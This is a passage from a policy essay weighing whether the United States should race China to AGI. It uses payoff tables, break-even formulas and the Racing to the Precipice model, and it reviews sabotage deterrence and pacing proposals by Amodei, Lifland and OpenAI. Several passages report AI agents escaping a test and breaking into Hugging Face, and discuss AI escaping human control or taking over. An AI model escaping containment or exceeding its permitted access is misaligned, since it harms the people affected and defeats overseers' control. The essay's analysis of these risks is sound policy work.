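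A secret programme is harder to rule out. The original Manhattan Project was secret, and the Chinese government publishes only what it chooses to. But a programme large enough to reach AGI first would need a big share of China's advanced chips, and companies already short of them would notice. A small military project could stay hidden, but it would probably be behind the companies.

Qian objects, more convincingly, that Chinese laboratories may be working towards AGI without calling it that. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a system that records AI agents' use of tools and feeds the records back into training. The institute claimed the system had also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026, MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, claimed that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Anthropic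 reported a similar share in June. Neither Chinese organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement, so an analyst searching for that term would miss both announcements.

This objection is strong, because if AI research can speed itself up, a company could start the process just by making better coding tools. But it also means that the United States would be competing with companies that want customers and could stumble into AGI. The Chinese state would have to take over their work before it could use it to dominate anyone. China may also be content to stay close behind rather than be first. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes a visitor to Beijing in 2024 who found "quiet confidence" among investors and scientists that the country wouldn't fall far behind in AGI.

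### How a belief in a race can start one

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table of payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so it doesn't matter what each country believes about the other. It matters a great deal if racing is dangerous enough. Suppose each country still gets 3 if neither races, and a country that holds back while the other races still gets 0. But the risk from its own AI cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1.5. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability p, it can expect

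racing: 2.5(1 − p) + 1.5p = 2.5 − p

holding back: 3(1 − p) = 3 − 3p.

Both countries would prefer that nobody raced, but each does better by racing if it thinks the chance that the other will race is above one in four. The numbers are only illustrative, but a false rumour could start a real race in this way. Political scientists call a similar problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

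People on both sides already reason this way. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) reports often hearing Americans argue that they can't slow down because China won't. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that other companies would build the technology even if he stopped, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Liu is only one researcher and was partly thinking of his own career, but Anthropic's leaders say much the same about China.

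American talk of a race can also weaken advocates of caution in China. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which begins by declaring a race for global dominance, a few days before a major AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Sacks, who attended the conference, heard a Chinese participant say that this made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. Threats of force would make it harder still. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a proposal that the United States start preparing to attack Chinese data centres if necessary to keep China from reaching AGI, and a Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that Americans think AGI is worth a war.

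So far, though, the effect on Beijing seems weaker than Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning of a self-fulfilling prophecy suggests. Americans have talked loudly about a race to AGI since at least 2024, but the Chinese government still hasn't pooled its chips or launched a crash programme. It may not believe the talk, or it may doubt that AGI is near. If it doubts that AGI is near, it would help only for a while if Americans toned down their language, because Chinese officials can also see what the models do.

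## Whether the gain from racing is worth the added danger

Even if AGI is near, a lead would be decisive and China wants to win, a country could still do better by going slower. Racing improves its chance of being first but also makes disaster more likely. Most people who favour racing admit this but think being first is worth the risk. Some add that a fast American project would be safer than the alternative.

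### The case for speed

The simplest argument for moving quickly is that more people will die if superintelligence is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. Bostrom thinks developing it is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease.

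Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he expects death rates to fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds, which would give people about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

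These limits compare launching superintelligence at once with never having it, but the dispute about racing is mostly about whether to build it sooner or later. Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research gradually lowers the risk. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero when the initial risk is low. In many cases he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A country in a close race would find it hard to pause, because its rival could overtake it.

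He counts only people who are already alive. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction. Some people alive today also object to his advice. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

Even by Bostrom's standard, racing would have to save a lot of time. Suppose it adds five percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 410 million lives. About 62 million people die each year, so racing would have to bring AGI forward by more than six years to make up for it, even if nobody died after AGI arrived. Someone who believes China is only months behind can't claim that racing saves that much time, because Chinese AI would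 presumably find the same cures a few months later.

The political argument is stronger. A dictatorship with a decisive advantage could abolish free elections everywhere and stay in power indefinitely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe the hope that a liberal democracy with the same advantage would leave other countries alone or spread its own freedoms.

Some supporters of racing also claim that a Chinese project would be less careful, in which case an American victory might lower the total risk. The evidence for this is thin. Chinese companies release strong models whose safeguards anyone can remove, so they seem less careful about misuse by hackers. But this summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into another company. That doesn't prove American companies are more careless, since they have the most capable models and publish a good deal about their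 failures. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, notes that Xi Jinping mentioned "loss of control" in a recent speech, but a speech is weak evidence of what Chinese laboratories do.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose that the United States has a 70% chance of being first if it doesn't race and an 85% chance if it does. Suppose also that racing raises the chance of catastrophe, such as AI escaping human control for good, from 5% to 10%. Give a world in which the United States is first a value of 1, a catastrophe 0, and a world in which China is first some value v. The expected values are then

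not racing: 0.95 × (0.70 + 0.30v) = 0.665 + 0.285v

racing: 0.90 × (0.85 + 0.15v) = 0.765 + 0.135v.

Racing is better only if v, the share of the future's value that would remain after a Chinese victory, is below two thirds. Racing therefore makes sense for someone who thinks a Chinese victory would destroy half of that value, but not for someone who thinks it would destroy a quarter. The inputs are only illustrative, and modest changes to them shift this threshold considerably.

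| Change to the example | Race only if v is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe to 6% | 0.93 |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe to 15% | 0.37 |
| Racing raises the risk of catastrophe to 20% | 0.09 |
| Racing raises the US chance of being first to only 75% | 0.17 |
| China races in response, so the US chance stays at 70% | No value from 0 to 1 |
| A Chinese project carries a 20% risk whatever the US does | 0.83 |

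People disagree most about v. Aschenbrenner fears a permanent dictatorship, so his v is presumably close to 0. Katzke and Futerman point out that in one common theory of international relations, a state considers being at a rival's mercy no better than extinction. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. A government that thinks both outcomes are equally bad will build superintelligence. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when colleagues feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

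The value of v also depends on whether a lead would be decisive. If China gets there first and the United States has the same systems six months later, v is close to 1. If v is 0.95, racing isn't worth even one extra percentage point of risk in this example. A lead of a few months probably wouldn't let either country impose its will on a nuclear power, so a v well above two thirds seems more plausible than one near 0, unless the lead is likely to grow very large.

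Nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe. According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". The calculation also depends on how much of the risk comes from hurrying, which is even harder to estimate. For comparison, *Superintelligence Strategy* says Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The five percentage points of risk that racing adds in the example are nearly 17,000 times that limit.

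### "Racing to the Precipice"

The calculation takes the added risk as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show how competition creates that risk. Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety builds AI first. That team's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

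A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the teams' enmity. Teams don't care who wins if e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster to them if e is 1. So 1 − e has the same role as v in the break-even calculation.

Suppose first that no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of ε × se/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins now, its AI is more dangerous. This costs ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

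s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. Safety is therefore lower when there are more teams, when they hate each other more, and when μ is small, so that cutting corners matters more than skill.

The result changes if every team knows every team's skill. The leading team then chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in skill over the second team. At that level, the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake that it would rather lose. A leader with a small lead therefore has to be reckless to stay in front. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ set at 1.5.

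| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

The percentages depend on the assumptions that skill is evenly spread and that safety always slows a team down, so they are not forecasts. If careful work also makes AI more reliable, and so more useful, teams have less reason to skimp on safety. The model also assumes that a single team wins and that its safety alone determines the outcome for everyone, and it includes no government that could set a minimum safety standard.

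The finding that ignorance is safest is especially fragile. It holds only if teams don't know even their own ability, but American and Chinese companies constantly test their models against each other's. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder trust-building, which may matter more than the effect in the model. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, because a desperate, low-skilled team is then less likely to win. The finding that lower enmity reduces the risk is more dependable because it holds in every version of the model.

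The version of the model where everyone knows everything also offers some support for racing, because a bigger lead lets the leader be safer, as Aschenbrenner argues. But the lead has to come from skill, or from something like better chips or well-kept secrets, because a team that gets ahead by cutting safety has already given up the safety that its lead was supposed to allow.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

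Supporters of racing usually see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. The tables show what a country gets from each choice. The first repeats Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the prisoner's dilemma, and the second uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers for the trust dilemma.

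| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Racing is always the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the trust dilemma a country does best by doing the same as its rival. If the rival will race with probability p, holding back is worth 10(1 − p) and racing is worth 2 − p, so a country should hold back unless it thinks p is above 8/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on the rival could be far from perfect and still be good enough. That conclusion depends on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint. If it is only moderately worse, racing can be the better choice even when the chance that the rival will race is as low as one in four.

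They choose the second table because the racers' own assumptions make winning dangerous. A superintelligence able to defeat every army could also destroy the country that built it, if that country lost control. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in ability, which would leave the least time to learn how to control the system. A rival that understood this might attack first. Whoever commanded the system could also overthrow their own government. A country with an 80% chance of avoiding each of these three dangers would have only about a 50% chance of avoiding them all.

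This is a strong reply to anyone who expects a godlike superintelligence within months of AGI. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring a large but limited military advantage, because the danger of losing control might then be limited too. However, a limited advantage would also give less reason to take unusual risks.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an exact condition for two equally matched countries. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

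(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c,

and holding back together is stable when c is larger. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so the left side is what it expects to gain. If A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.2, and any cost above that makes cooperation possible. In this model, the second country to accelerate adds no further danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, and if it is, holding back is worth more than their formula implies.

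They also consider a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to race later if the other races now. This threat is weaker if AGI may arrive soon, because little time would remain to punish a country that cheats. Short timelines therefore make cooperation harder to sustain when the first-mover advantage is large. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models shared risks that build up over time and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

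*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has a simpler rule. Take the world without superintelligence as 0, winning as W and doom as a loss of D. If the rival holds back, a country should build only if the chance of doom is below

W / (W + D).

The limit is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to China because a country can't lose to a rival that isn't building. A commenter on the essay objects that leaders might value winning enormously, since it could save them from dying of old age. That would raise the limit, and it is one reason a president and the head of an AI company might see the race as different games.

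Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also revise the racers' payoff table, but their changes don't fully achieve what they want. They lower the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint. But against a rival that races, racing still pays 1 and holding back pays 0, so racing is the better choice if there is even a slight chance that the rival will race.

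Their conclusion does hold if we add their further argument that racing makes the rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival races 20% of the time if the country holds back and 80% of the time if it races. Holding back is then worth 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, and racing is worth 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.4. They don't say what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, and China's behaviour so far supports that view.

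### Attacks by the country that is falling behind

A country about to lose a race for decisive power has a reason to stop its rival while it still can. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives two precedents from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

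Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence can avoid a serious risk of war in only three cases. The rival may not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing. The leader may keep its progress secret, which would be very hard when satellites can see its huge data centres. Or the rival may believe it can still win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead comfortable enough for the United States to slow down would also be the most likely to alarm China.

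Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a war would follow. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. Rendall and colleagues think an attack becomes more likely if the leading country's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race could also cause a war indirectly, by worsening tensions over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, or by encouraging governments to let AI make military decisions faster than people can check them.

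In Perry World House's collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable. One danger before AGI is that nobody knows who is ahead or what the systems can do, and rivals that misjudge their chances are more likely to fight. Faster development would shorten this period, but it would also give governments less time to agree on what they would treat as an attack.

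In the break-even calculation, war adds to the risk of catastrophe. If racing raised the chance of a war as bad as losing control by five percentage points, on top of the five points of risk it already adds, v would have to be below 0.37, instead of 0.67, for racing to be worthwhile.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of attack as a source of stability. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with spying, then move to hidden sabotage, such as bribing an employee to tamper with the training data. If that failed, they could openly hack the data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station, with missiles as a last resort.

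Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the world is already close to this situation, because large AI projects are much easier to damage than to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike before it was finished. They want governments to keep the standoff stable by making clear what would provoke each kind of attack, building data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. They hope for a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

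The scheme requires rivals to recognize a dangerous project in time. This is harder than detecting a missile launch, because AI has been speeding up AI research gradually, inside companies that hide most of the details. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's data and staff, could only roughly estimate the speed-up there. A rival's intelligence agency might know much less, and the rival might then attack too late or attack a data centre that was doing something else.

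Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that sabotage can only delay superintelligence. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, and eventually a developer could do without the large data centres that are easy targets. AI may also become so good at fixing software flaws that hacking stops working, leaving missile strikes as the only option. They note that even states with strong hackers have rarely caused severe, targeted damage by cyberattack. A long standoff could also lead each side to train AI to outwit and overpower the other side's, which would make it harder to get AI that accepts human control.

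They don't reject deterrence altogether. A delay would give safety researchers more time, and an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war, so they can't tell whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more dangerous. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite as a precedent for covert sabotage, neither started a war nor stopped Iran's nuclear work, which suggests a modest role for such sabotage.

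Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for the dangers of AGI instead of trying to win the race or stop its rivals. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and build defences against hostile AI, regardless of who built AGI first. These preparations are useful at any pace of development, and they would raise v by making it less disastrous to come second.

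### What speed does to safety research

Supporters of racing argue that safety research needs powerful AI. Methods that control a weak model may fail on a strong one, and researchers can't find out until they have a strong one to study. Powerful models could also do much of the safety research themselves. On this view, slowing AI development would also slow safety research, so it would bring little benefit.

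Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept some of this, but they reply that researchers also need time with each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each model before a more dangerous one replaces it. A supporter of racing can answer that AI also makes the researchers faster. That answer holds only if safety research speeds up as much as everything else, but competition pushes companies to put people and chips into making models more capable. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to its Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked. It reportedly broke the promise and disbanded the team in 2024.

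Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is too dangerous to train further or release. These tests are useful only if somebody is willing to stop when a model fails them. A company in a race has a strong reason to fix a problem just well enough to continue.

Technical research can't deal with every risk. Besides AI that seizes power, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list misuse by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that together bring down society, and a gradual transfer of decisions to AI because everyone who keeps humans in charge falls behind. Perfectly obedient AI would directly remove only the risk of AI seizing power, and it might make misuse easier. Laws, treaties and public debate could help with the other risks, but they take time, and AI can't speed them up nearly as much as it speeds up programming.

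Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States get far enough ahead to spend part of its lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes the government would want to spend it that way, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence has the right goals. The plan also assumes that China would wait quietly while the United States took its time.

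### Concentrated power at home

Katzke and Futerman doubt the assumption behind the political case for racing, that an American victory would be a victory for democracy. If superintelligence can defeat foreign armies, the president, general or company head who controls it can also defeat opponents at home. A race makes this more likely because it favours secrecy and leaves little time for Congress, the courts or the public to decide who should be in charge.

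Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution, with its separation of powers, to prevent this. Supporters of racing can add that a free press and independent courts offer some protection, while a Chinese superintelligence would belong to a one-party state from the start. The comparison is fair, but those institutions work because officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman suggest that AI would need to be able to refuse them too. Somebody would have to decide which orders it should refuse, build that into the system, and make sure the people in control couldn't remove it.

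A modest risk of this kind is enough to change the result of the break-even calculation. Suppose the chance of a takeover at home reduces the value of an American victory from 1 to 0.85 if the United States races, but leaves it at 1 otherwise. If v is 0, meaning that a Chinese victory is as bad as a catastrophe, racing is worth 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.65, slightly less than the 0.665 for not racing. A supporter of racing would answer that a slower project could also end in a takeover. If the risk were the same either way, the value of an American victory would fall equally under both options, and racing would again be worth more at v = 0.

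## Whether regulation or a slower pace would cost the United States its lead

The effect of AI regulation on the United States' lead over China depends on the restraint. Some restraints would delay the United States by a few days, while others would eliminate its whole lead, so the argument opponents of regulation often make, that any restraint on American companies would let China win the race, is too broad.

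Safety rules require AI companies to do things such as test their models for dangerous abilities and report accidents, but don't otherwise limit how fast they develop AI. Pacing limits how fast AI capabilities grow so that safety work can keep up, for instance by capping the computing power companies may use for research. A halt stops the training of more capable models, and a country that halts alone loses about a month of its lead for each month the halt lasts.

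### What safety rules cost

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, tried to estimate the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He looked at that year's main proposals, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The proposals would require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

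He assumes the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he takes to be worth a lead of one to two years. He estimates the cost of the tests from two non-profits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, whose yearly budgets he puts at $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company like OpenAI. He expects OpenAI's next big model to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% overall. He adds another 1% for the demands he expects next, such as outside audits. The United States could then train a model 10 / 1.02 = 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times.

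His figures also imply that if a tenfold advantage is worth a lead of 12 to 24 months, raising costs by a factor of k would shorten that lead by a fraction equal to log₁₀(k).

| Rise in training costs | Advantage left, from 10 | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 2–4 weeks |
| 100% | 5.0 | 4–7 months |

The last row shows a worst case that Alexander himself raises, in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and governments pass ten such rules.

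The lead lost depends only on how much costs rise, so it would be the same if the ratio were not ten to one but nine to one, as *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), a study for the research group Forethought, estimates, or about five to one, as the Federal Reserve's figures imply. The guess about training costs matters more. If a big training run costs $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same tests add 1% to its cost, or 10% with the tenfold allowance for complexity and delay.

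Alexander's rule for converting compute into time seems to overstate how much China would gain from a rise in American costs. The rule implies that American models should be at least a year ahead, but they have been only four to eight months ahead in recent tests. If a tenfold advantage in compute is worth only six months, a 2% rise in costs shortens the lead by less than two days.

A more serious weakness is that Alexander treats delay as an expense. A company that has to pause for 30 days to wait for an auditor loses that time however many chips it has. His estimate holds for the disclosure and testing rules of 2025, but it doesn't cover the waiting periods and speed limits proposed in late 2026.

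Alexander compares these costs with the effect of chip exports. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026. Smuggling at the usual rate would cut this to ten times, and large legal sales of advanced chips to about two. Someone worried about losing to China should therefore care far more about chips than about safety tests. Yet David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, opposed safety regulation and worked to loosen the chip rules. Anthropic disagrees with him on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap.

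Rules on the use of AI could set the United States back more than rules on its development. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires any institution that makes decisions with AI, such as a school or hospital, to assess every year whether it discriminates. A trillion-dollar company can absorb the fixed cost that development rules add to each training run, but a small clinic might give up on AI rather than do a yearly assessment. China hopes to gain most from widespread use of AI, so Alexander thinks falling behind in use would hurt the United States most.

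Some safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. A rule that prevented the theft of one leading model would save far more time than the few days of delay it caused.

### Spending a lead

A country that is L months ahead can stop for up to L months to work on safety without falling behind. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on this, and Amodei described the same idea in his ChinaTalk interview. He accepted that the United States would fall behind if it only slowed itself down, so he wanted export controls to create a margin first. With a two-year lead, he thought, the country could perhaps spend six months making its AI safe. A quarter of the lead measured in 2026 would be only one or two months.

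The leader can also slow down instead of stopping. If it works at a fraction f of its full speed while the follower carries on as before, it loses 1 − f months of its lead each month, so the lead lasts

L / (1 − f)

months. At half speed, a six-month lead lasts a year.

The follower might slow down too. *America First*, an essay about open models, suggests that coordinated pacing by American companies would also hold back developers abroad who build on American work, though its author calls this speculation. Suppose a share c of the follower's progress comes from copying and slows down with the leader. The lead then lasts

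L / ((1 − f)(1 − c))

months. The table shows how long a six-month lead would last.

| Leader's speed | Follower does all its own research | Half of its progress is copied |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 months | 120 months |
| 75% | 24 months | 48 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
| Halt | 6 months | 12 months |

Suppose the United States is a year away from dangerous AI at full speed. At half speed it is two years away, which gives safety researchers an extra year. If China does all its own research, it passes the United States after one year. If half of China's progress comes from copying the United States, the two countries reach the dangerous level at the same time.

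Nobody knows L or c well enough to plan this precisely. A government that believes its lead is six months when it is really four will slow down for too long. It could also use up its lead just before automated research would have made that lead much more valuable.

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down without losing any of its lead, because its main advantage is in chips. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one. He estimates that if their AI were equally good, the American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast. This is consistent with research speed rising with the square root of computing power. Under the same assumption, the American laboratory could match Chinese research with 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety and security. If it used twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese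 laboratory, it would still pull ahead.

The past few years don't obviously support the figure of 1.9. If American laboratories had been progressing nearly twice as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should have grown by several months a year, but it has stayed at around half a year. Copying could explain this. Another possible explanation is that people did most of the research until recently, which made extra chips less useful. Either way, slowing down would be safest once American companies had better protection against copying and theft. Parrack thinks a slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

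He also doubts that racing gets a company to AGI faster. OpenAI's safety failures led to forced pauses and a cancelled release, which delayed it by weeks to months, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of suspicious activity by its agents. If working at 90% speed prevents a six-week stoppage each year, it saves slightly more time than it loses. Nobody has shown that it would prevent one, but it is clearly unrealistic to compare a slower pace with an uninterrupted sprint.

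### Amodei's September plan

Calls for a slower pace spread through the industry after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking for the means to slow development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that one signer, OpenAI's Leo Gao, compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after the break-in and that the industry might have to pace itself.

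The companies wanted the government involved because none of them could credibly slow down alone. A company that did so would risk losing ground to less careful rivals, and someone neutral had to verify that the others were slowing down too (Fortune, 2026). Then on 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*).

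Four days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that automated research might advance AI faster than people can learn to understand and control it, and that a swarm of agents more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

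He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators such as METR the sort of access employees have, so that they can check its training methods and whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, partly because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
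3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to verify them.

Bauschard quotes Amodei's passage on China and explains that, in Amodei's view, democracies can slow down alone only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slowed down more than that, Amodei fears, China would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid.

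Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the measured US lead is four to eight months. He hopes to widen it by keeping chips and chipmaking machines from China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes his prediction that this would work over three to five years. But he also thinks a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. The controls may therefore widen the lead too slowly for the United States to pause as long as he wants and stay ahead, unless China also agrees to slow down or depends heavily on copying.

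Bauschard finds a deeper inconsistency in Amodei's writing. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control and transform society, but when he writes about China he assumes that the same AI will obediently serve familiar governments. He could reply that both dangers are possible and that a country has to prepare for both. But his limit makes sense only if falling behind China is the worse danger, and he mostly asserts this rather than arguing for it.

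### The five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for American legislation. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. His first three principles are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. These would mostly add cost without stopping research, although he also wants the government to be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The last two principles would directly limit the speed of development.

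The fourth principle is a waiting period. After developing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the period. This would give people time to examine each new model before it helps build its successors. The fifth principle is to control the pace of frontier development itself, mainly by blocking models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

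Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that if the waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of wide distributions. If only American companies had to wait, the first delay would use up a quarter to a half of their lead, and the second might use up all of it.

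Anthropic's voluntary measures are milder. It will try a 14-day waiting period, which Lifland thinks would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks if the company kept to it throughout. It is also delaying one large training run by six weeks, but its other research continues, so in Lifland's model dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later. He thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer.

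Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for research. An inspector can count chips more easily than judge whether a new model is safe enough. He also doubts that Amodei's plan would give researchers enough time, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead would last. He would pause research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a deal with China. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

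### OpenAI's limits on capability

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would rise in stages, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

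The agreement needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

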